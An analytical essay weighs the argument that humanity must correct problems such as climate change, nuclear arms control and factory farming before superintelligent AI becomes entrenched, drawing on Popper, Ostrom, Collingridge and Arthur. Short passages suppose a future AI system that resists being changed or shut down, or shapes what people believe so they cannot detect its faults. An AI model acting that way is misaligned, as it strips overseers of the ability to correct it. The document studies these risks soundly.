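# Whether humanity can correct its large-scale problems before advanced AI becomes entrenched in culture

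## The argument and its terms

Some people who write about AI risk argue that humanity has only a limited time to repair its large collective problems. Climate change, arms races and political polarisation are hard to stop, but they depend on human beliefs, labour and institutions, so people can still change the outcome by changing their minds, withholding their work or reforming their institutions. A superintelligent AI system built into the economy, government and culture might leave people without that influence. Proponents of this argument, called the closing window, conclude that correction is possible now and may become impossible, or much harder, once advanced AI is part of how society works.

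Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, defines superintelligence slightly more strictly, as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones.

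Writers on AI call the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence "takeoff". The reference entry *AI Takeoff* distinguishes a soft takeoff, which would last years or decades, from a hard one, which would last minutes, days or months. Legislatures and courts could respond during a soft takeoff, but in a hard one they would have to rely on whatever they had already put in place.

### The premises

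The argument has four premises:

1. Today's large collective problems are correctable: people can still detect them, agree to change them and change them, at a bearable cost and before the damage is permanent.
2. A superintelligent system embedded in culture might not be correctable.
3. By default, such a system may become embedded before people have corrected those problems.
4. Whatever people have not corrected by then will carry forward or get worse.

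The conclusion is that correction is urgent now.

History is the best test of premise 1. Many of these problems are collective action problems, in which each party does best for itself by acting in a way that leaves them all worse off. Cases where countries or communities solved such problems support the premise. Harms that went on for decades even though nearly everyone recognised them count against it, as do cures too expensive for any electorate to accept.

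Nobody can test premise 2 directly without building a superintelligence, so the evidence has to be indirect. Researchers can test whether existing AI models resist changes to their goals, and historians can study how societies got rid of older technologies they had come to depend on. Much depends on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets the people responsible for it change it or shut it down without resistance. A corrigible superintelligence would weaken the premise considerably but not refute it, because people can come to depend on a machine they are technically able to switch off, and some researchers expect a "gradual disempowerment" in which people lose influence as AI takes over their work.

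Premise 3 compares the speed of AI with the speed of social repair. Forecasts of AI progress and figures on adoption help estimate the first, and the time that past reforms took helps estimate the second. *The Problem* gives a reason to expect AI to be faster. Once people have found a way to automate a computational task, computers have generally gone on to do it far better and faster than humans, so human-level generality would probably lead to superintelligence quickly. Its examples include board games, but these have a clear score, which governing a country lacks, so the pattern may not carry over to everything. Embedding could also lag behind capability, since a laboratory could own a very capable system for some time before hospitals and ministries relied on it. Governments could use that time or lengthen it.

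Premise 4 depends partly on whether AI systems inherit the faults of the human records they learn from, and on whether the people who profit from an unsolved problem would also control the AI. The premise could hold for some problems and not others. For example, an AI system that made clean energy very cheap might largely end climate change but leave censorship or inequality worse than before.

Even someone who accepts all four premises has to compare acting now with acting later. Suppose a given effort would raise the chance of correcting some problem by *g* if made now, and by *h* if made later while the problem is still correctable. *L* is the chance that the problem will no longer be correctable by then. Acting now does more good when *g* > (1 − *L*) × *h*, or equivalently, when *L* > 1 − *g*/*h*. If later effort would be no more productive, any chance of losing the opportunity favours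 acting now. If better tools, including AI, would make later effort twice as productive, acting now does more good only if *L* exceeds 50 percent. If they would make it ten times as productive, the threshold is 90 percent.

So the "might" in premise 2 is not enough by itself to support the conclusion. Someone who expects AI to help a great deal can take the risk of losing control seriously and still prefer to wait. The formula leaves out the harm an uncorrected problem does in the meantime, which is a reason to act early. It also leaves out the option of slowing AI down, which would lower *L* over any given period and make it safer to take longer over the repairs.

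### What the terms mean

A dripping pipe in a shared house is a *correctable* problem because the tenants can see the stain, agree to split the bill and call a plumber before the ceiling comes down. If they cannot agree on who pays, the problem may stop being correctable, even though any plumber could fix the pipe.

A change is *reversible* if people can undo its effects. For example, a tenant can put a sofa back after moving it, but can't undo burning a hole in it.

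A technology, custom or belief is *entrenched* when it has become hard to remove because many other things depend on it. For example, people are free to change an old phone number, but it becomes more trouble with each bank, school or doctor that has to be given the new one.

An outcome shows *path dependence* when it depends on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. For example, students who choose seats more or less at random on the first day of a course often keep them all term.

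*Lock-in* is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes are likely. Similarly, a builder can give wet concrete almost any shape, but it is hard to reshape once it has set. The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Lukas Finnveden use the word in a related sense, for values or other features of the world that would persist for an extremely long time.

A problem can be correctable even if some of its damage is irreversible. If a factory's waste has killed off a species of fish found only in one lake, the town can still stop the pollution, but nobody can bring the fish back. Premise 1 requires only that people can stop a problem. A critic who points to permanent damage has shown that delay is harmful, but not that the problem is beyond correction.

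A phone number can be entrenched because other things depend on it, but it isn't locked in if a determined owner can change it in a tedious afternoon. If the only written copy of a family recipe burns and nobody remembers it, the loss is locked in even though nothing depends on it. Evidence that schools and offices have come to rely on AI is therefore evidence of entrenchment, but not necessarily of lock-in. Premise 2 makes the stronger claim, which requires that removing AI become unbearable or that something else stop people from making the change.

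The definition of "correctable" shows what that something else could be, since a superintelligent system could defeat any one of the definition's conditions. People who get their news and statistics through the system might never detect its faults. They might detect the faults but fail to agree, because the system also shapes what voters believe. The system might resist being changed. Power grids and hospitals might depend on it so heavily that switching it off would kill people, or it might do permanent damage before anyone could respond. A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for another, since even a working off switch is of little use to people who cannot tell that anything is wrong.

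### Collective agents that run on human minds

One version of the argument begins with the claim that AI takeoff has, in a sense, already started. Its proponents say that movements, ideologies and corporations already act like misaligned superintelligences, meaning very capable agents whose aims differ from those of the people they affect. These collective agents compete for land, money, political power and attention, and the competition favors those best at surviving, whether or not they benefit their members. The word "agent" here describes how a large group produces results that few of its members would have chosen, without any hidden mind directing it.

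Proponents cite tax returns in the United States as one example. The technology to make filing far easier exists, but taxpayers still fill in forms every year, partly because of lobbying. Replacing the head of a tax-software company would change little, because a chief executive who gave up a profitable lobbying campaign would risk losing the job to someone who would start it again.

People have some leverage over a collective agent because it can think and act only through them. An ideology needs believers, and a corporation needs staff and customers. Digital AGI would end this dependence by moving the planning and the work from human brains to computers. A profit-seeking organisation that ran entirely on software would have no practical need for human health, consent or understanding, and people could no longer weaken it by leaving. Proponents therefore think that researchers who work only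 on making future AI safe are working on the last stage of a process that people can influence better now. They also hold that people lack the will to make AI safe rather than the technique, and that if the whole world agreed AI was dangerous, making it safe would be one more problem to solve. They cite the birth of modern science as evidence that people can create a collective agent that serves them well.

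Critics have replied that repairing present collective agents, for example by making politics saner, may not change what a future AI pursues. A misaligned AI would probably be a new kind of agent with its own goals. The stock example is a machine that converts everything it can reach into paperclips, a goal that no movement has today.

Proponents accept most of this. They reply that what matters is whether these collective agents will build AGI, not whether the two sets of goals are similar. Competing companies and governments are no better at giving an AI system their own aims than individuals are at giving it humane ones, but they are far more able to produce AGI, perhaps by accident.

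That answer restores a link between present reform and future AI, but it narrows the argument. It supports reforming the institutions that build, fund and regulate AI, and is a much weaker reason to think that progress on some unrelated problem would make AI safer. Reform would also leave the engineering still to be done. Making a superintelligence safe may involve technical obstacles that take a long time to overcome, and a well-meaning society could still fail to overcome them.

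A different objection, from evolutionary biology, is that ideas may mutate too fast to evolve into capable agents. Complex machinery can evolve only if its parts survive copying, and ideas change almost every time people pass them on. Faster mutation speeds up change, but it also lowers the fitness a population can maintain, because working parts break as quickly as selection can put them together. If an idea has 100 parts and each has a 1 percent chance of going wrong in a retelling, the whole idea arrives intact about 37 percent of the time. If each part has a 5 percent chance, it arrives intact less than 1 percent of the time.

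Proponents cite the Crusades, Nazism and civilisation itself as proof of what spreading ideas can do. These cases show that ideas can have enormous effects, but not that they have evolved the means to achieve anything in particular. An avalanche also has large effects without having evolved to produce them. This objection seems weaker for organisations with written rules. Scripture, statutes and company manuals are copied much more faithfully than rumours, so a church or a corporation could accumulate useful adaptations that a slogan could not. Premise 1 can rest on the more modest claim that groups produce outcomes few of their members want, and that these outcomes depend on human participation. The bolder claim, that collective agents develop defences against anyone who tries to correct them, needs its own evidence. If true, it counts against premise 1, because such defences would make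 problems harder to correct.

Some critics would reverse the order and align AI before trying to fix society. They argue that AI might be easier to align, because incumbents resist reform of existing institutions, while engineers designing a new AI system start with fewer opponents. Others doubt that anyone knows how to repair a culture on purpose. Movements that set out to free people from bad ideas have often ended up spreading worse ones. The scientific revolution did produce better habits of thought, but they came out of work aimed mostly at explaining particular things, such as how objects fall.

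### Society as a system that regulates itself

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, also thinks superintelligence is already here, but he is much less alarmed by it. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a talk he gave in November 2025 at the Berkman Klein Center. Weyl applied the word to corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, all of which can do things individuals cannot, and said superintelligence in this wide sense has existed for thousands of years. His model was James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things and their environment form one self-regulating system.

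Feedback keeps such a system in order. Weyl's main example was the Kaizen system in Japan after the Second World War, in which factory workers received selected information about the wider production process and their part in it, which helped them improve their own step. He also stressed common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, every onlooker can see that the emperor is naked, but nothing happens until a child laughs in public. Without common knowledge, people may each detect a problem and still fail to act together to correct it.

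Weyl thinks that censorship in China and divisive social media in the West both damage common knowledge. His suggested remedy is Polis, a tool used in Taiwan that shows people how posts fall into ideological clusters and where seemingly opposed ideas overlap. He called it a kind of vaccine against polarisation. The Harvard Gazette account includes no measurements of its effect, so Polis is better seen as an example of how correction might work than as proof that it does.

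Weyl's view of AI nearly reverses premise 2. He argued that digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because the systems then lack the feedback that would keep them stable. In his view, closer integration with society would make them safer and more useful. Proponents of the closing window think that integration might put AI beyond correction.

The two sides may mean different things by integration. Every office in a country could use an AI system that none of its users could alter, and that would be integration without feedback. Weyl wants systems that change in response to the people who take part in them. His examples show that this can happen when a system needs its participants. A carmaker that ignored what its workers noticed, for instance, would have made worse cars. A superintelligence that could do all the work itself might lose nothing by ignoring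 people, in which case somebody would have to design the feedback in and maintain it.

Self-regulation is also weaker than correction. A thermostat set to 30 degrees will hold a room at that temperature however uncomfortable the people in it are, and a society can keep up a custom that most of its members privately dislike. Correction requires that people be able to change what the system maintains.

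## Whether today's large problems can be corrected

To correct a large problem, people have to detect it, agree that it is a problem, have the means to fix it, and act in time. Premise 1 is that people can still do all four for today's main problems.

London's cholera epidemics show that a society can correct a large problem without agreeing on its cause, though many thousands of Londoners died first. In 1854 the physician John Snow traced an outbreak in Soho to a single water pump, but the health authorities went on blaming foul air. Four years later a hot summer made the Thames stink badly, and Parliament paid for new sewers, largely to get rid of the smell. The sewers also kept sewage out of the drinking water, and London had its last major cholera outbreak in 1866, in a district that the new system did not yet serve.

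A problem can look manageable at every step and still be unlikely to get fixed. If each of the four steps had an independent 80 percent chance of success, all four would succeed only 41 percent of the time. In practice, the steps affect each other. For example, people find it much easier to admit that something is wrong once they have a cheap remedy.

### Popper, Deutsch and Harari on error correction

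The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) for what he called piecemeal social engineering. He thought reformers should look for the worst evils of the day and change one institution at a time, instead of rebuilding a whole society from a blueprint, because nobody can foresee all the effects of a reform. If a government changes only its health insurance and things get worse, people can see what went wrong and undo it fairly easily. But if it changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change did the harm, and the people who ordered it have good reason to silence complaints. Popper valued democracy on similar grounds, because voters can remove a bad government without bloodshed.

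Some changes can't be made in small steps. Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on one morning in September 1967, because moving the lorries first and the cars later would have been disastrous. Popper's method of making small changes and correcting mistakes also works only if people survive the mistakes, which is a serious limitation when the mistake might be a nuclear war.

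The physicist David Deutsch built on Popper's work but emphasized knowledge more. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argued that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow, provided they create the right knowledge. Whether they create it depends on their society. A static society changes so slowly that its members hardly notice, because its customs and beliefs survive by discouraging criticism. In a dynamic society ideas survive by withstanding criticism, so people can find and correct errors. Deutsch thinks almost every society in history was static.

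The bolder claim about collective agents is that they develop defences against correction, and his account offers a mechanism for this. A belief that makes people afraid to question it has such a defence, even if nobody designed it. But his optimism is about what is possible in principle, and people may find the solution only after a problem has done its damage.

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari examines self-correcting mechanisms, the means by which an institution finds and admits its own errors, such as peer review in science or independent courts in a democracy. He contrasts scientific bodies, which reward members for exposing mistakes, with the Catholic Church, which held its scripture to be infallible and so could blame errors only on the people who read it. Harari doubts that more information is enough by itself to correct errors. Printers spread the works of astronomers,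 but they also spread *The Hammer of the Witches*, a fifteenth-century manual for witch-hunters. He also thinks that an institution that keeps publicising its own mistakes has more trouble keeping order.

All three writers mainly explain how people come to see and admit an error. They say less about the very common situation in which everyone knows what is wrong but keeps doing it.

### Why a known error can persist

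Suppose ten parties can each pay 1 towards something they all want, such as a cleaner lake. Each payment produces benefits worth 3, which all ten share equally. A party that pays therefore gets back only 0.3 from its own payment and loses 0.7, whatever the others do. If all ten pay, each receives 3 and gains 2. Each party does best for itself by not paying, even though every party can see that it would be better off if all of them paid.

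A fine of 0.8 for not paying reverses the incentive. Refusing now costs 0.8 while paying costs 0.7, so a selfish party pays. Any fine above 0.7 would work, and if everybody pays, nobody has to collect the fine.

| Other parties that pay | Result of paying | Result of not paying | Result of not paying, with the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

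Even without fines, four parties can benefit by contributing together. Each gains 0.2, even if the other six contribute nothing. The four would need a pact in which each contributes only if the other three do, since any one of them would gain by dropping out while the rest carried on. Fines have a similar weakness, because someone has to set up and fund the system, and each party would rather leave that to the others.

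The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described such traps in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, and a filter costs $300 a month. If every farm installs a filter, each spends $300 to avoid $1,000 of damage. But a farmer who removes the filter saves $300 and loses only $1, so one farmer after another does this. Alexander listed four things that stop such competition from destroying everything people value: spare resources, physical limits on what competitors can do, the need to please customers or voters, and coordination. He expected technology to weaken these protections, and doubted that people could preserve what they value for long without a benevolent superintelligence.

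In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a whole system was likely to be getting something badly wrong when the people who decide would gain little from the fix, when they cannot tell good information from bad, or when the system is broken in several places at once, so that nobody can improve it alone. His best-known example concerns infants who could not digest food. American hospitals fed them intravenously with a soybean-oil product that could damage the liver, although doctors in Boston had reported since 2006 that a fish-oil product available in Europe seemed safer. Fining any one party would not have solved this, because the manufacturer, the regulator and the hospitals each had reasons to wait. The error was corrected when the US Food and Drug Administration approved the fish-oil product in July 2018, less than a year after Yudkowsky's book came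 out, but this was too late for some of the children.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who had escaped from traps like Alexander's. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade any citizen to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The rule was easy to enforce because neighbours could count cows. The official who levied the fines kept half the money as his pay. Ostrom found that long-lasting arrangements tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, rules that the users had a say in, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small and rose for repeat offenders.

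Repetition helps explain why these arrangements last. Suppose the ten parties play the game repeatedly, and each keeps paying as long as everyone else has paid. A party that cheats gets 2.7 once instead of 2, and nothing after that. If *d* is the chance of another round, paying is the better choice when 2/(1 − *d*) is at least 2.7, that is, when *d* is at least about 26 percent. Villagers who expect their grandchildren to graze animals on the same meadow would put the chance far higher. But under this strategy, a single misunderstanding would end cooperation for good. Small penalties for a first offense avoid this because they let the offender resume cooperating.

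Ostrom's cases show that people can end such a trap without an outside ruler. They don't show that people usually do, because she deliberately chose long-lived successes and also described failures, including overcrowded fisheries in Turkey. She concentrated on small communities of 50 to 15,000 people who depended heavily on a shared resource. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Ostrom and four colleagues explained why global resources are harder to manage. Far more people use them, those people have less in common, and they have only one planet to experiment on. Countries also have to consent to any treaty that binds them, so the worst offender can refuse to sign.

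Alexander and Ostrom agree about the structure of the game but disagree about how often the players manage to change it. Only evidence from real cases can settle this disagreement.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone screens out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1985 scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention that year, and in 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified it. Countries have phased out 99 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to a World Meteorological Organization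 figure reported in Infostart's Hungarian article *Fény az alagút végén* (2026).

A single year's measurements can give a misleading picture of the ozone layer's recovery. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, the ozone deficit was 36.7 million tons, more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, with an average area of about 25 million square kilometres during its peak weeks. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the protocol, attributes its size mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex, a ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole could have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square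 kilometres larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak. It also gives the 2070s as the expected date of recovery, more than eighty years after the protocol was signed, even though governments stopped most of the emissions within a few decades.

Monitoring has to continue for all that time. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, had started rising again some years earlier. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. According to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026), WMO now warns that the world is losing its ability to track the recovery. A new violation could therefore go unnoticed for longer.

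The ozone case went well partly because its incentives were unusually good. The protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that did not join, which worked like the fine in the ten-party game. Richer countries set up a fund to cover the extra costs of poorer ones. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest of them, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes. The United States hardly faced a dilemma, because its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to Americans would far exceed the costs even if the country acted alone. It was like a party in the game whose own share of the benefit exceeds its payment, and which therefore pays regardless of what the others do. Ordinary people gave up very little, since their refrigerators still worked.

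### Climate change

Scientists also detected climate change early. Governments set up an international panel of climate scientists in 1988, signed a climate convention in 1992, and agreed in Paris in 2015 to hold warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C.

The newest official assessment of countries' progress in cutting emissions is the *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published in October. Global greenhouse gas emissions were about 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, almost the same as the year before, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). To keep warming as close to 1.5°C as is still possible, countries would have to cut emissions from that level by 18 percent by 2030 and 45 percent by 2035. Their current pledges, if all kept, would cut emissions by only 5 to 8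 percent by 2030 and 11 to 15 percent by 2035. UNEP expects warming by 2100 to reach 2.8°C on current policies, 2.6°C if countries deliver their pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets.

These figures are bad, but much better than the outlook a decade ago. When governments signed the Paris Agreement, the world was heading for about 4°C of warming, according to a 2025 article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015, but have grown by 0.8 percent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Solar capacity has also grown seven times faster than UNEP's 2015 scenarios assumed. UNEP reviewed more than 220 evaluations of climate policies and found, according to Mail & Guardian, that policies for the electricity sector cut emissions by an average of 9 percent compared with having no such policy,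 while carbon taxes and trading schemes were associated with cuts of 5 to 13 percent. These cuts are far short of 45 percent in ten years, so countries would need to combine many such policies.

Agreement has recently weakened. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming if countries fully delivered their pledges, and a year later the figure was 2.6°C. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reported that Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the 2026 report, attributed the worse outlook to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions. US emissions also rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, the largest increase of any country, and the US president has called climate change a hoax.

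The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres describing the emissions gap as "now a leadership gap". Leaders matter, but even a conscientious one faces the incentive in the ten-party game, because each country bears the full cost of its own cuts and shares the benefit with everybody. The number of parties is not the main obstacle, since the G20 countries produce about three quarters of global emissions and a fairly small group could therefore make most of the cuts. The Paris Agreement has no equivalent of the fine. The European Union has taken a step towards one by applying a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and some other goods since January 2026.

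UNEP concluded that the world can no longer limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no temporary overshoot. In its most favourable scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That return would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, roughly eight years' worth of current emissions, and UNEP is unsure whether people can remove that much.

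Cooling the planet later would also leave some of the damage in place, a subject UNEP covered in a separate September 2026 report, *Limiting Overshoot*. Extinct species won't come back, and glaciers and sea levels would not recover within the lifetimes of people now alive. Glaciers could lose more than a quarter of their mass by 2100 and add 9 to 12.5 centimetres to sea level, according to Outlook Business' *Earth's 1.5C climate goal is slipping away*. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* reported that a rise of 5 to 10 centimetres, which scientists expect by 2050, would double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific. Larger losses are possible but less certain. They include the West Antarctic and Greenland ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest and the Atlantic currents that keep much of Europe warm, according to PBS's *Global warming will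 exceed 1.5 degree limit, UN says*. The Japanese research centre JIRCAS noted that the danger of crossing the thresholds for such losses grows with both the peak temperature and the time spent above 1.5°C.

Apart from these thresholds, the opportunity to limit climate change shrinks gradually. At the present rate, carbon dioxide emissions add about 0.1°C to peak warming every five years. So a government that has missed 1.5°C still has as much reason as before to prevent the next tenth of a degree, and probably more. Some campaigners fear the public will conclude that there is less reason to act. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) criticized *Limiting Overshoot* for barely mentioning the phase-out of fossil fuels.

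### Nuclear arms control after New START

Governments recognised the danger of nuclear weapons almost at once, but the United States and the Soviet Union still built tens of thousands of them. They later got rid of most of them. The US government reported a stockpile of 3,748 warheads in September 2023, 88 percent fewer than its peak of 31,255 in 1967. Two governments that deeply distrusted each other corrected a large part of the problem through a series of limited agreements, much as Popper recommended.

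Inspection made these agreements possible. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in February 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In the last full exchange of figures, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed strategic warheads and the United States 1,420. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor ready, which ended the last binding limits on the world's two largest nuclear arsenals.

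Agreement broke down first, when Russia suspended the treaty and blamed American support for Ukraine. American officials had also come to want limits on China, whose government refused to negotiate, arguing that its arsenal was far smaller. Three countries will find a bargain harder to strike than two did, because equal limits would leave each country outnumbered by the other two combined. The loss of inspections then made detection harder, because satellites can count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile.

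The United States and Russia know how to reduce their arsenals, since both have dismantled thousands of warheads. They also know how to make new ones, so any reduction lasts only as long as the agreement or habit behind it. Unlike the harm from global warming, the harm from nuclear war wouldn't build up gradually with each tenth of a degree. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one in fifty years would be about 40 percent. Nobody knows the true figure. But a society can't count on learning from a nuclear war afterward, so it has to correct the problem before one happens.

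### Factory farming

People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, mostly chickens, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Researchers generally estimate that most of them live on factory farms, which keep large numbers of animals in close confinement. The conditions themselves are easy to detect, because anyone who gets inside a shed can film them. Scientists have also made progress on whether the animals can suffer. In 2024 a group of researchers signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, affirming strong scientific support for the view that other mammals and birds have conscious experiences.

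People who accept these facts can still disagree about whether factory farming is an error. Some believe an animal's pain matters about as much as similar pain in a human. Others give human interests priority, or object to the worst conditions but not to raising animals for meat. Better measurements of pain would help, but would not settle how heavily to weigh that pain against cheaper food.

In September 2022, about 63 percent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to ban factory farming with a transition of up to 25 years. The result suggests that many people who dislike factory farming don't consider it bad enough to justify the cost of ending it. It doesn't show that most Swiss people see nothing wrong with factory farming, because the campaign was also about food prices and imports, and Switzerland already had fairly strict rules.

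Narrower reforms have done better. The European Union has banned barren battery cages for hens since 2012. After 1.4 million people signed a petition against caged farming, the European Commission promised in 2021 to propose a wider ban by the end of 2023, but it missed that deadline. Alternatives to farmed meat are also reaching the market, slowly and against resistance. In 2020, Singapore approved the sale of meat grown from animal cells, and Italy banned it in 2023.

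The ten-party game fits factory farming badly. If all ten parties are farmers and shoppers, they may already have the outcome they want, and none will ask for a fine. The animals bear most of the harm but are not among the parties. Popper's voters can remove a bad government and Ostrom's villagers can complain about a neighbour's cows, but farm animals can do neither. Critics of factory farming often cite the abolition of slavery as proof that a society can come to see an accepted practice as a grave wrong. The comparison gives some reason for hope, but enslaved people helped bring about abolition by rebelling, escaping and publishing accounts of their lives, whereas animals depend entirely on human advocates.

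Ending factory farming has no obvious deadline, and people could do it now or in fifty years. But ending it later would not help the animals that die before then.

### How far the premise holds

People completed all four steps for the ozone layer, although monitoring still needs protection. With climate change, they have failed to act in time, mainly because agreement on who should pay came late and remains weak. The nuclear powers have lost an agreement they once had, and with it some of their ability to check on each other. With factory farming, people disagree at an earlier point, about whether there is an error to correct.

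The ozone case shows that countries can correct a global problem, but it is poor evidence that they can correct the others, because the conditions that made it easy are mostly missing elsewhere. Replacing CFCs meant changing a few products, while replacing fossil fuels means changing how people heat homes, travel and make steel. There are few nuclear powers, but each regards its weapons as protection against the others, so none sees disarming alone as in its interest. Even a well-designed treaty can't help much where most of the public does not want the result, as with a ban on factory farming. Other successes, such as the end of leaded petrol, add some evidence that large problems can be corrected, though people tend to remember the problems they solved and stop noticing the ones they have learned to live with.

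Some of the remaining disagreement is about the word "can". All ten parties in the game can pay, but none can make the others pay. Proponents of the closing window use the word to mean what humanity could do if it acted together, while Alexander and Yudkowsky mean what anyone inside the system can do, which is often very little. In the first sense, all four problems are correctable, or were until some of the damage became permanent. In the second, a problem becomes correctable only when somebody finds a way to change the incentives, as the negotiators in Montreal did with their trade rules.

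The evidence therefore supports a modest version of premise 1, that large problems respond to human decisions and that people, even enemies, have sometimes made the right ones together. It doesn't support the stronger assumption that people would fix today's problems if they had enough time. Climate negotiators have had more than thirty years since the 1992 convention, and arms control has moved backwards since 2020. The evidence also gives little reason to expect quick results. Even in the easy case, ozone depletion, governments took 13 years to get from Molina and Rowland's warning to the Montreal Protocol.

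## How technologies and customs become hard to remove

A technology or custom that people want to correct usually gains users in the years between the first warning and a remedy. Manufacturers design products around it, schools teach it, and people who earn a living from it defend it. Fuels, keyboards and marriage customs became entrenched this way long before anyone worried about AI.

### Collingridge's dilemma

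Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission on the motor car worried most about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. Few people owned a car then, so Parliament could have shaped the technology fairly easily. But the commission did not foresee smog, or suburbs where people without a car could hardly buy food. By the time those problems were obvious, millions of people had arranged their homes and jobs around driving.

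The sociologist David Collingridge described the "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it cheaply but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, attributes much of the later difficulty to groups that grow up around a technology and want it to continue. The people who sell a harmful machine may therefore prevent a government from replacing it, even when the government can afford to.

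Collingridge wanted people to make decisions that they could easily reverse, so that they would discover a mistake early and correct it at little cost, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. For example, a town that is unsure where its residents want to travel can run buses for a year before it lays tram tracks. The drawback of this flexibility is that the town spends that year without trams, which may carry more passengers than buses.

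*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that Collingridge's dilemma is not really a dilemma. One reason to agree is that a technology's entrenchment and people's knowledge of its effects both grow gradually. If a harm shows up after five years and the technology takes thirty to spread, people have many years in which they know enough to act and acting is still practical. The dilemma is severe only when a technology spreads faster than people learn about its effects.

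### Arthur's model of adoption

The economist Brian Arthur showed how a technology can become hard to displace even if everyone chooses sensibly. He set out his model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), a working paper for the Austrian research institute IIASA, and published the standard version in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Economists resisted the idea, and according to IIASA the paper went through 14 rewrites in six years.

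Suppose there are two technologies, A and B, and each becomes worth 1 more to new users every time someone adopts it. This can happen because makers improve a product as they gain experience, or because users benefit from one another. The reference article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, which benefit more from a track gauge when more of the lines they connect with use it. Half the population starts out valuing A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half values A at 8 and B at 10. People arrive one at a time in random order, choose whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it.

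At first people follow their own tastes, so A's lead over B goes up and down like a tally of coin tosses. Once A leads by more than 2, even people who prefer B get more from A, so everyone picks A from then on and its lead keeps growing. If people follow their own taste when the two are equally good for them, one option takes over in this way after only nine adopters on average. If the first adopter picks A, A's chance of winning rises from one half to two thirds.

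Someone who wanted to persuade newcomers to choose B would have to make up the difference in value:

| A's lead | Payment to a newcomer who prefers B | Payment to a newcomer who prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 8 | 12 |
| 20 | 18 | 22 |

When A leads by 10, a newcomer whose own taste favors B still values A at 8 more than B, so a government would have to pay that person 8 to choose B. To bring the lead down to 2, where tastes matter again, it would have to pay eight newcomers in a row. This costs 52 in total if people who favor A and people who favor B arrive alternately. Starting from a lead of 20, it costs 207, so waiting until the lead has doubled makes correction about four times as expensive.

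If one technology leads by 10, a subsidy of 1 for its rival changes nobody's choice, even if the government repeats it every year. Arthur also warned that a subsidy can be too large. If road and rail both get cheaper as more freight uses them, a small subsidy won't revive whichever has fallen behind, but a large one may drive out the other.

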